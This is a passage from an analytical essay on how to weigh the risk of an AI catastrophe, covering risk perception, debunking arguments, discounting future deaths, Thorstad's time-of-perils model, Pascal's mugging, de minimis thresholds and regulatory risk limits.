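In research on older hazards, the public often worried more than experts. Paul Slovic, who worked on the affect studies described above, summarised this research in *Science* in 1987. When members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' judgments largely followed the number of deaths per year, while the public's depended on other qualities of a hazard. The most important was dread, a cluster that includes lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. Another cluster covered hazards that are new, cannot be observed or have delayed effects. People also tolerate less risk when they have not chosen it.

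Superintelligence has nearly all of these qualities. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes even present-day AI as a typical case of high novelty and low perceived control. Going by Slovic's findings, people would probably fear superintelligence more than an equally deadly hazard they know well. Dread is partly reasonable, however, because a hazard that could kill everyone at once may have killed no one so far, and a ranking by annual deaths would put it last.

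Some people may also be inclined to worry about hazards in general. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions about AI and placed 29% in a class they named "Extreme Alarm". The more concerned a class was about AI, the more severe its members thought the driving hazards in their own communities, such as speeding and drunk drivers. For some respondents, alarm about AI may come more from temperament than from AI itself. But driving is dangerous, killing roughly 100 people a day on American roads, and these respondents may be right to worry about both.

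Vivid stories can also push estimates up. Efendic and colleagues cite an experiment in which photographs of flooded houses raised people's estimates of risk. Detail has a similar effect. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though any flood that fit its question would also fit the first group's. A scenario in which a named company builds a particular system that escapes in a particular month can feel more believable than the bare claim that AI might escape human control, yet each added detail makes it less probable. The same is true of stories about AI curing a named disease by a given date.

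People who worry about AI risk can also have a stake in the conclusion. AI safety researchers often depend on donors who think the danger is great, and writers of alarming books want them to sell. Critics of the AI companies add that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the companies' products are. These motives can bias someone's reading of the evidence just as owning shares in an AI company can.

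### What an explanation of a belief can show

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not settle whether it is true. An optimist may believe that AI is safe because he owns shares in AI companies, and a pessimist may believe that it will kill everyone because she watched *The Terminator* when she was young. Rejecting either belief because of its origin would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The shareholder may still have an excellent argument, and anyone can check it without knowing what he owns.

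The experiments also do not settle whether people underestimate a risk. Readers of the text praising nuclear power lowered their estimates of its risk even though the text contained no information about risk. But their original estimates may have been too high, in which case the new ones were closer to the truth. Showing that people underestimate the danger from AI requires evidence about the danger itself as well as about how people judge it.

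Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. In 2011, the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the structure of "debunking" arguments, which challenge a belief by pointing to its origin. They need one premise about what caused the belief and another that this cause would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which people tend to leave out.

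The worked example can show how much difference it makes. Start with a 5% risk, and suppose that an insider who has seen the safety tests calls the programme safe. Suppose also that she would say so in 90% of cases where the programme is safe and in 30% of cases where it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the risk is now

(0.05 × 0.3) ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7%.

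Her statement has cut the expected deaths from 400 million to about 138 million. If her job depends on the programme and she would call it safe 90% of the time whether or not it was safe, her statement is not evidence and the risk stays at 5%. If her interest makes her only somewhat less candid, so that she would call a dangerous programme safe 60% of the time, the risk falls to about 3.4%. The risk does not rise above 5% in any of these cases. Discovering that a reassuring witness is biased removes a reason for confidence, but it is not evidence of danger. Similarly, if a campaigner would have predicted disaster whatever the tests had found, her warning should be ignored and the risk judged on the other evidence.

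Debunking therefore works best against beliefs that rest on trust or a general impression, including many answers to opinion polls and some of the experts' estimates. It also affects how much weight to give to agreement. A thousand engineers' agreement that AI is safe should count for a lot if each has examined different evidence, but for little more than one engineer's opinion if they all think so because they use the same helpful product every day. Agreement among a thousand people who fear AI because of the same film likewise adds little to the opinion of one of them.

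## Does a catastrophe count for less because it lies in the future?

Economists usually give a loss less weight the later it comes, and someone could discount a future catastrophe in the same way. The discount rate sets how quickly that weight falls. At 3% a year, a loss of $103 next year counts the same as a loss of $100 today, and a loss t years away keeps 1/1.03ᵗ of its weight. Governments use such rates to decide whether dams, railways and climate policies are worth their cost. Whether the method also fits a decision about superintelligence depends on why a later loss should matter less.

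### The Ramsey rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, published the standard framework in 1928. In the formula that economists now name after him,

discount rate = δ + γ × g.

Here δ is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives less weight to later welfare only because it is later. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people have more of it.

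If γ is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and if γ is 2, it does a quarter as much. Consumption that grows by 1.6% a year doubles in about 44 years. At that rate, if γ is 1, an extra dollar in 2070 would do half as much good as an extra dollar now. If our descendants will be much richer than we are, giving something up to make them slightly richer is a poor bargain.

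That is a reason to discount goods, but not deaths. Someone with twice the income doesn't lose half as much by dying. Analysts often convert deaths into money before discounting, which can hide this difference. But people spend more on their own safety as they grow richer, so the amount assigned to each death should rise over time. If it rises as fast as consumption and γ is 1, the rise exactly offsets the growth term, and only δ reduces the weight of a later death.

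The growth term also depends on the economy continuing to grow. Building on work by the economist Robert Barro, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) give a formula in *Discounting disentangled* for an economy that might suddenly collapse. If γ is 2 and consumption normally grows by 1.6% a year, the growth term is 3.2%. A 1% chance each year of a collapse that wipes out 40% of consumption lowers the term to about 1.3%, because savings would be worth most to people who had just lived through the collapse. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors is therefore a reason to discount less.

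Some economists skip the formula and take the discount rate from the interest on safe investments. A million dollars invested at 3% grows to about $369 million in 200 years, so if saving a life still cost the same by then, waiting to spend the money would save far more lives. This is a good argument about when to spend money, but it doesn't make the later deaths less bad, and it fails if the people the money was meant to save die before it is spent. In the worked example, ten years of interest at 3% would add about a third to a safety budget, but by then it would be too late to make the programme safe.

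### Ten years and two hundred years

Suppose someone applies an ordinary discount rate to deaths anyway. The table shows how much the risk in the worked example would count if it were ten years away and if it were 200 years away.

| Discount rate per year | In ten years, the 5% risk weighs like | Expected deaths in ten years count as | Expected deaths in 200 years count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 400 million | 400 million |
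| 1% | 4.5% | 362 million | 55 million |
| 3% | 3.7% | 298 million | 1.1 million |
| 7% | 2.5% | 203 million | 530 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, an event 200 years away keeps about 0.3% of its weight, and at 7% the possible end of humanity weighs less than the crash of two large airliners. But over ten years, even a 7% rate leaves half the weight. Reducing the risk to a hundredth of its weight in ten years would take a rate of about 58% a year. Discounting helps the optimist somewhat more if the danger is further away. If it were 30 years away, the 400 million expected deaths would count as 165 million at 3%, which is still enormous.

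The same discount applies to the benefits. If they arrive in the same year as the deaths, it cancels out and the break-even point stays at about 421 million lives. If the cures and the growth came on average 20 years after the moment of danger, a 3% rate would raise that figure to about 760 million. (Economists who model AI's effect on growth or lifespans discount both sides too, and there the rate can matter more, because the benefits continue for decades.)

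### Is later welfare worth less?

The figures in the table favor the optimist too much, because they use full discount rates and only δ can apply to deaths. Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and attributed the practice to a weak imagination. Drupp and colleagues list two other prominent economists, Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod, as sharing his view.

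In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, preventing one death in Cleopatra's day would have been worth more than preventing 700 million deaths now. Few people would accept that, and it is just as hard to accept that preventing one death now is worth more than preventing 700 million deaths equally far in the future.

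The best-known modern dispute is about climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance each year that humanity would not survive. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% and held that discount rates should fit the returns people get on investments. With the growth term included, Stern's central rate was 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate was 4.5%. A loss a century away keeps about 25% of its weight at Stern's rate and about 1.2% at Nordhaus's, so they disagreed sharply about how fast to cut emissions. The choice matters much less for deaths ten years away, where only δ applies: the 400 million expected deaths count as 396 million with Stern's δ and 345 million with Nordhaus's.

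One argument for a positive δ is that without it the present generation would have to make extreme sacrifices, because almost any loss today is small compared with a benefit that continues indefinitely. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions, a society with δ at zero should save at least two-thirds of its income. Parfit answered that this shows only that there is a limit to what one generation must give up. A parent can refuse to work 20 hours a day for her children without believing that their welfare matters less each year. The argument also concerns sacrifices for other people's sake, but the main victims of a catastrophe in ten years would be the present generation.

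Stern saw some force in one other argument, that people may care more about those who are closer to them. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, defends a version he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren. The tie weakens with each generation, so we may give each one somewhat less weight than the one before. This doesn't imply that later people have a lower moral status, just as a man can care most about his wife without thinking that strangers are inferior to her.

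Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. He claimed that special ties make no difference to whether we may inflict grave harm, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. You would have a much stronger reason not to divert it if that person were your own child.

Parfit also pointed out that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate, because we owe something even to strangers, and a distant descendant shouldn't count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen agrees, and notes that at a constant 1.5%, one person now would count for as much as about 1,710 people in 500 years, which seems to him too partial to kin. He suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500 of a present person's. With that floor, 10 trillion people in the far future would still count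 for as much as 20 billion people today.

Kinship is no reason to discount the deaths in the worked example. Most of the people who would die in ten years are alive now, and most of the rest would be their children, so if closeness is what matters, we should discount their deaths least.

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues asked 627 researchers who had published on discounting what values they would recommend. Of the 180 who gave a figure for pure time preference, 38% chose 0.1% or less, and zero was the most common answer. The median was 0.5% and the highest answer 8%. Over ten years, the median rate would reduce the 400 million deaths to about 381 million, and the highest to about 185 million. A survey of economists can't settle a moral question, and most of those contacted gave no figure, but hardly any of the specialists who did recommended a rate that would make a catastrophe ten years away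 look small.

### We may not survive to see the future

Even someone who sets δ at zero has a good reason to discount a promised benefit, because there may be nobody left to receive it. A woman of 90 sensibly pays little for a bond that matures in 20 years. How much to discount depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability that a person or civilisation that has survived so far will die in the next year or century. Stern's 0.1% a year is a hazard rate, equivalent to about 9.5% a century.

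Discounting for the chance that something else kills everyone first also makes little difference over ten years. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction per century from causes other than the programme, which is a very gloomy assumption. If the risk is constant, it is about 0.22% a year, or 2.2% over ten years, which lowers the 400 million expected deaths to 391 million. An optimist can't lower the figure further by adding the danger from AI to the annual risk, because that danger is what people are deciding whether to accept.

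The hazard rate matters far more over many centuries. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have argued that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because humanity's future could contain so many lives. Ord also thinks the risk is about one in six by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that a risk this high undermines, rather than supports, the claim that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

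He starts from a simple model, which Ord also used. Each century in which humanity survives has the same value v. Each century also carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Let F be the expected value of the whole future. To get any of it, humanity has to survive the present century, which has a probability of 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, worth F. Therefore

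F = (1 − r)(v + F), which gives F = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20%, F is 0.8v/0.2 = 4v. The future is then worth only as much as four centuries, even if humanity could last for a billion years, because humanity will probably not last long. With r at 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries as it was. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings v + F, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

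(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The gain does not depend on r, the level of risk. When r is 20%, halving this century's risk (f = 50%) raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. When r is 2%, halving it raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 99%, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Halving a higher risk is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity can then expect a shorter future.

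Measuring the cut in percentage points gives a result even less favorable to pessimists. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2% risk.

Half of the value of a century of human life is a great deal by ordinary standards. But the model rules out the claim that the far future makes even tiny reductions in risk more important than anything else. In Thorstad's example, an action that reduces this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of the value of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

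He also tests less restrictive assumptions. If each later century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth 10v, halving this century's 20% risk gains 2.5v. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100v, halving it gains 22.5v. If every century is worth v, but people could somehow halve the risk in every future century at once, they would gain 5v. None of these gains is astronomical. Longtermism is the view that the best thing we can do now is to benefit the far future. These results let its opponents give the far future little weight without claiming that later people matter less.

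### Will the danger pass?

The obvious objection to the model is that the risk may not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control their power. If humanity survives this period, the risk might fall to almost nothing. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the far future's importance, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

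Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries and that the risk per century afterwards is s, so that a safe future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. The gain from cutting this century's risk is then

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first part covers the dangerous period and never exceeds f × v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table applies this formula to halving a 20% risk.

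| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8v | 1.8v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, since she can expect a long life if she survives the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does, so she has more reason to make her remaining days pleasant.

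Sagan and Ord hope that the danger will pass quickly because humanity will become wiser, and Ord speaks of virtues such as patience and unity that civilisation as a whole could acquire. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. He also thinks a world government would make too little difference to produce a time of perils. It would care about everyone's safety, whereas a country with 5% of the world's people may care only about its own, but that makes extinction matter at most 20 times as much to the government that decides, and he thinks a much larger change is needed.

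Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk would then rise for a while and later fall, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who fear AI and engineered pathogens think it comes from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety because each would rather leave the cost to others.

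Others hope to reduce the risk by settling other planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only about one in 10,000 per century. A superintelligence that had taken control of Earth could probably take control of a colony on Mars too.

These replies show that nobody has argued convincingly for a short time of perils. They don't show that one is very unlikely, and Thorstad needs nearly that to keep the expected gain small. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. The expected gain from halving this century's risk is 0.1 × 80v + 0.9 × 0.5v, or about 8.5v. That is 17 times the simple model's result, and nearly all of it comes from the scenario this person considers unlikely.

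The danger in the worked example passes after one moment, but other risks, such as pandemics and wars, remain. Removing the programme's 5% risk saves 5% of whatever the future is worth. If the other risks stay at 20% a century, the gain is 0.2v, and if they are only 0.1% a century, it is about 50v. The value of preventing an AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how large the non-AI risks are.

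Superintelligence might also end the time of perils by helping people manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument but sets it aside as too large for his paper. If the argument is right, success and avoiding failure are both worth more, and whether to hurry depends on how dangerous waiting would be. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the programme's risk from 5% to 2.5%. If other risks total 20% a century, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 95.4%, barely better than the 95% from launching on schedule. If other risks total 5% a century, the chance is about 97%, and the delay is clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival.

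### The people alive now

Thorstad's result limits what anyone can claim on behalf of the far future, but it doesn't reduce the 400 million expected deaths in the worked example, which counts only people alive when the catastrophe comes. He accepts that some efforts to reduce the risk may be worth their cost for present people alone.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes for the sake of people alive today, even if future generations do not matter at all. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in the next 100 years at 17% or more. If the danger is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten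 years.

They acknowledge that the estimate for AI is especially speculative, and that the danger may be lower in this decade than in later ones. But 1% is about ten times an American's chance of dying in a car accident over the same period. Even if the estimates are ten times too high, the risk is about as large as that of dying in a car accident, which governments already spend a lot of money to reduce.

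## May a very small probability be ignored?

Most people ignore small risks every day, such as the risk that a falling roof tile will kill them on the way to the dentist. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely may want to ignore it too. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith defines a de minimis risk as one so small that people may legitimately ignore it when they make a decision. Smith notes that the term comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A de minimis threshold is the probability below which a risk counts as de minimis.

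The roof tile example does not show that anyone needs such a threshold. Someone who multiplied every outcome by its probability would also go to the dentist, because the benefit of healthy teeth outweighs a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Working out the probability of every possible accident would take too long, which is a good reason to use a threshold as a rule of thumb. But the rule should be set aside when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort of calculating. The case for a strict threshold, which applies however much is at stake, comes from stranger examples.

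### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by offering a reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the name. In his version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

The mugger offers to take the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet and bring back ten times that sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would, so it is a bad offer. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the sum. Pascal trusts this promise much less, since he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. So far Pascal can justify refusing, because his confidence falls as the promise grows.

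The mugger now claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has them and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so his expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands the wallet over.

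If Pascal assigned the offer a lower probability, the mugger could compensate by promising more days. If Pascal instead set the probability at exactly zero, no evidence could ever raise it under the standard rule for learning from evidence, as Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Yet Pascal ought to find the offer more believable if the mugger took him to the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger claims to work his magic.

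Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint of a particular ale. The stranger says that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly disease, and that the brewery also develops vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The story is absurd, but if it were true, humanity's future would be at stake, so the descendant again seems obliged to pay.

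### Where to put the threshold

Pascal could keep his wallet if he ignored probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this idea in the early eighteenth century to solve a related puzzle, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. Bernoulli suggested ignoring very unlikely endings, but he left open how unlikely they had to be.

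The French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. That was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable men of that age do not worry about. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), set his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen. The St Petersburg game is worth about $13 with Buffon's threshold, because only the first 13 tosses count, and about $50 with Monton's.

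Monton argues that expected value is a good guide for someone who makes the same bet many times, since the results average out, but that people live only once and will never face enough very unlikely bets to win one. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves, but finds it weaker in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and the unlikely bets average out over all of those choices. Neither argument fits human extinction well, since it can happen only once and so cannot be averaged over many cases.

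Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes the more modest claim that people may ignore small enough probabilities but don't have to. As Wilkinson explains the reasoning, people have limited time and cannot give an exact probability to everything, so any sensible rule has to allow a margin of error. One such rule is that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. With a margin of error, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is just above zero.

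Wilkinson objects that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, then they may ignore 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and eventually everything. He also notes that Smith seems to prefer a version in which the threshold varies with the decision. When the number of outcomes is finite, that threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one. Under this version, Pascal still has to consider the mugger's offer, and nobody could use the rule to dismiss a catastrophe from AI.

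### What goes wrong with a threshold

In the worked example, the 5% risk falls at a single moment ten years from now. If the same risk were instead spread evenly over the ten years, it would be about 1 in 73,000 a day. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately could ignore the risk on all 3,650 days, and so would ignore the whole 5%. If she applied the threshold to the whole decade, she would find that the same risk was 500 times too large to ignore.

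Kosonen points out that any outcome falls below any threshold if it is described in enough detail. For example, extinction by AI between one and two in the afternoon on a particular date is far less probable than extinction by AI. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, formulate a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible results of a choice from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, up to the threshold. All the ways in which AI might kill everyone are then grouped at the bottom of the ranking, and their probabilities add up to 5%. Someone with Buffon's threshold could ignore only a small part of that 5%.

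Tail discounting does not help when the decision itself is split into a series of smaller ones. Suppose a company decides each morning whether to run a dangerous system for one more day, and each day carries a 1 in 73,000 chance of the worst result. The company could ignore that chance every morning, but over ten years it would take a total risk of about 5%.

A large risk can also consist of tiny risks to many people. Kosonen imagines someone who celebrates by firing a gun into the air over a crowd. Suppose the crowd has 15,000 people, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of injury. Everyone enjoys the excitement and faces a risk below Buffon's threshold, so the shot seems good for each of them. Yet the chance that the bullet hits someone is 75%.

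It is also hard to decide where to set the threshold. Buffon's is 200 billion times as high as Monton's. A high threshold would lead people to ignore dangers that they plainly should not, but a low one would not always rule out paying the mugger. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold. But he puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers at one in a quadrillion. If he had also trusted the man to keep his word, the probability would have been above the threshold, and a large enough promise would have persuaded him to hand over his wallet. Kosonen remarks that a chance just above the threshold seems no better a reason to pay than a chance just below it. She thinks a vague threshold might reduce this problem a little.

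Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who use a threshold become indifferent between any two risks below it, even if one is much more likely or would have a far worse outcome. With Buffon's threshold, cutting the chance of human extinction from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in a billion would not be worth a cent, although it would lower the expected deaths from about 730,000 to eight.

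A person with a threshold may even pay for something she could have for free. In an example adapted from Kosonen, you hold a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize if you guess five numbers correctly, a 1 in 1,000 chance. If you succeed, the organiser will offer to swap it for a ticket that pays an enormous prize if you have guessed all seven. Today the chance of guessing all seven is 1 in 100,000, so you ignore it and think the swap would be a mistake. But once you know you have five right, the chance of seven is 1 in 100, and you will want to swap. You would therefore pay a fee now to stop the organiser from making the offer, though you could keep your ticket at no cost by refusing it. This objection does not favour Pascal's approach, because Kosonen shows that people who maximise expected value without an upper limit are open to similar exploitation in games like St Petersburg.

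Martin Smith tries to defend de minimis risk by adding a second measure, which he calls normic risk. An event's normic risk depends on how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen, not on how probable it is. A winning lottery ticket is very improbable but needs no special explanation, whereas a car whose brakes, steering and airbags all fail at once does. Smith's measure would not obviously let anyone ignore the risk from AI, because people who fear a loss of control think it could result from ordinary training and competition, without any freak accident.

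### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem is not limited to thresholds. They imagine a woman on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and she accepts. He keeps offering trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and she keeps accepting. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

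Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Every theory of such choices has to give something up:

- On a reckless theory, the last ticket really is better. However good a certain outcome is, and however tiny a chance may be, some prize is large enough to make the chance worth more.
- On a timid theory, she should refuse one of the trades. At that point no increase in the prize, even by a factor of a trillion, could make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
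- On an intransitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

Pascal was reckless when he gave up his wallet. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is timid, since no prize can make up for a step that takes the probability below that threshold. According to Cibinel (2023), precise versions of the threshold rule, including tail discounting, are not reliably timid, because they either give verdicts much like Pascal's or lead to circular preferences.

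Another way to be timid is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Many economists favour this, and Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require it ("utility" is a number for how much an outcome counts in a decision). If each extra happy day is worth less to Pascal than the last, and their total value can't pass some ceiling, the mugger eventually can't improve the offer much by promising more days.

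A limit on how bad an outcome can be would make a catastrophe count for less. Under a severe limit, for example, n billion deaths might count as n/(n + 1), so one billion deaths would count as 0.5 and 8 billion as about 0.89. A 5% chance of everyone's death would then count as about 0.044, the same as the certain death of about 47 million people. That is far below the 400 million expected deaths in the worked example, but still roughly the population of Spain. Any similar limit on the value of lives saved would shrink the benefits too.

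Limits of this kind have ethical drawbacks. Kosonen points out that near the upper limit, a chance of a vast number of extra happy lives could not make up for an equal chance of one more headache. The importance of an act would also depend on things it cannot affect. If a great many people had flourished in remote galaxies long ago, the world might already be near the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible, and Wilkinson makes a similar argument about events in ancient Egypt.

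Wilkinson concludes that it is better to be reckless, which he calls "fanatical". His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and spending it on research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He judges the research better. Most people who accept such verdicts do so because they already believe in maximising expected value, but his arguments rest on weaker principles. One is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning it.

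He also distrusts the intuition that his conclusion is crazy, because people handle small probabilities badly. In research he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good evidence that people ignore chances they should take seriously, but an intuition that is wrong about a 1% chance could still be right about a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

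In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and that it is not irrational to set it aside where it leads to paradox.

A decision about AI may not depend on who is right. The devil's trades need prizes that grow without limit, but in the worked example at most 8 billion lives are at stake. If the chance of losing them were one in 10 quadrillion, the expected number of deaths would be less than a millionth, and someone deciding by that number would rightly do nothing. The mugger's argument becomes strong again when people count future generations. Kosonen cites a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who take 10¹⁴ future lives as a conservative estimate. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of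 a percentage point would then save an expected million lives.

### Is the risk from AI that small?

Most estimates of the risk from AI are well above the philosophers' thresholds. Even the lower quartile in AI Impacts' latest survey, 1%, is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Kosonen also cites Greaves and MacAskill's view that even a very conservative assessment should assign at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse within the next hundred years. Asteroids are a better candidate for neglect, since Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet over the same period at one in a million, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Monton's.

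Regulators also set numerical limits on risk. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a range for cancer risks at contaminated sites, and aviation authorities limit how often critical parts of an airliner may fail. The table converts the worked example into the same units, again assuming that its 5% risk builds up evenly over ten years. Because the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk that it happens.

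| What the limit covers | Limit | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| HSE: highest tolerable risk of death for a worker, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| HSE: highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| HSE: risk of death that is "broadly acceptable", per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 |
| EPA: extra risk of cancer over a lifetime | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 (death) |
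| Aviation: each type of failure that would cause a catastrophic accident, per flight hour | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.75 million per hour |

The example exceeds every limit, and it exceeds the HSE's limit for the public fiftyfold. Regulators derived the aviation figure by assuming that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this type, so the target for all of them together is about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Per hour, the programme is only about six times as dangerous as that target allows. But a passenger spends only a few hours in the air, while the programme's ten years contain 87,660 hours.

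Some lower estimates fall within the limits, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030 would be about 1 in 56,000 a year. That is between the HSE's upper limit for the public and its "broadly acceptable" level. If it killed everyone, the risk would be about 1 in 5,600 a year, which is above the upper limit.

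The HSE's rules don't allow people to ignore a risk between those two levels. Whoever creates it must keep reducing it until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators also designed these limits for hazards such as factories and waste sites. If 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying because of it, one death is expected every ten years. The same yearly risk for everyone on Earth means 800,000 expected deaths a year, and if the risk is of a single accident that kills everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

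### The effect of one grant or one vote

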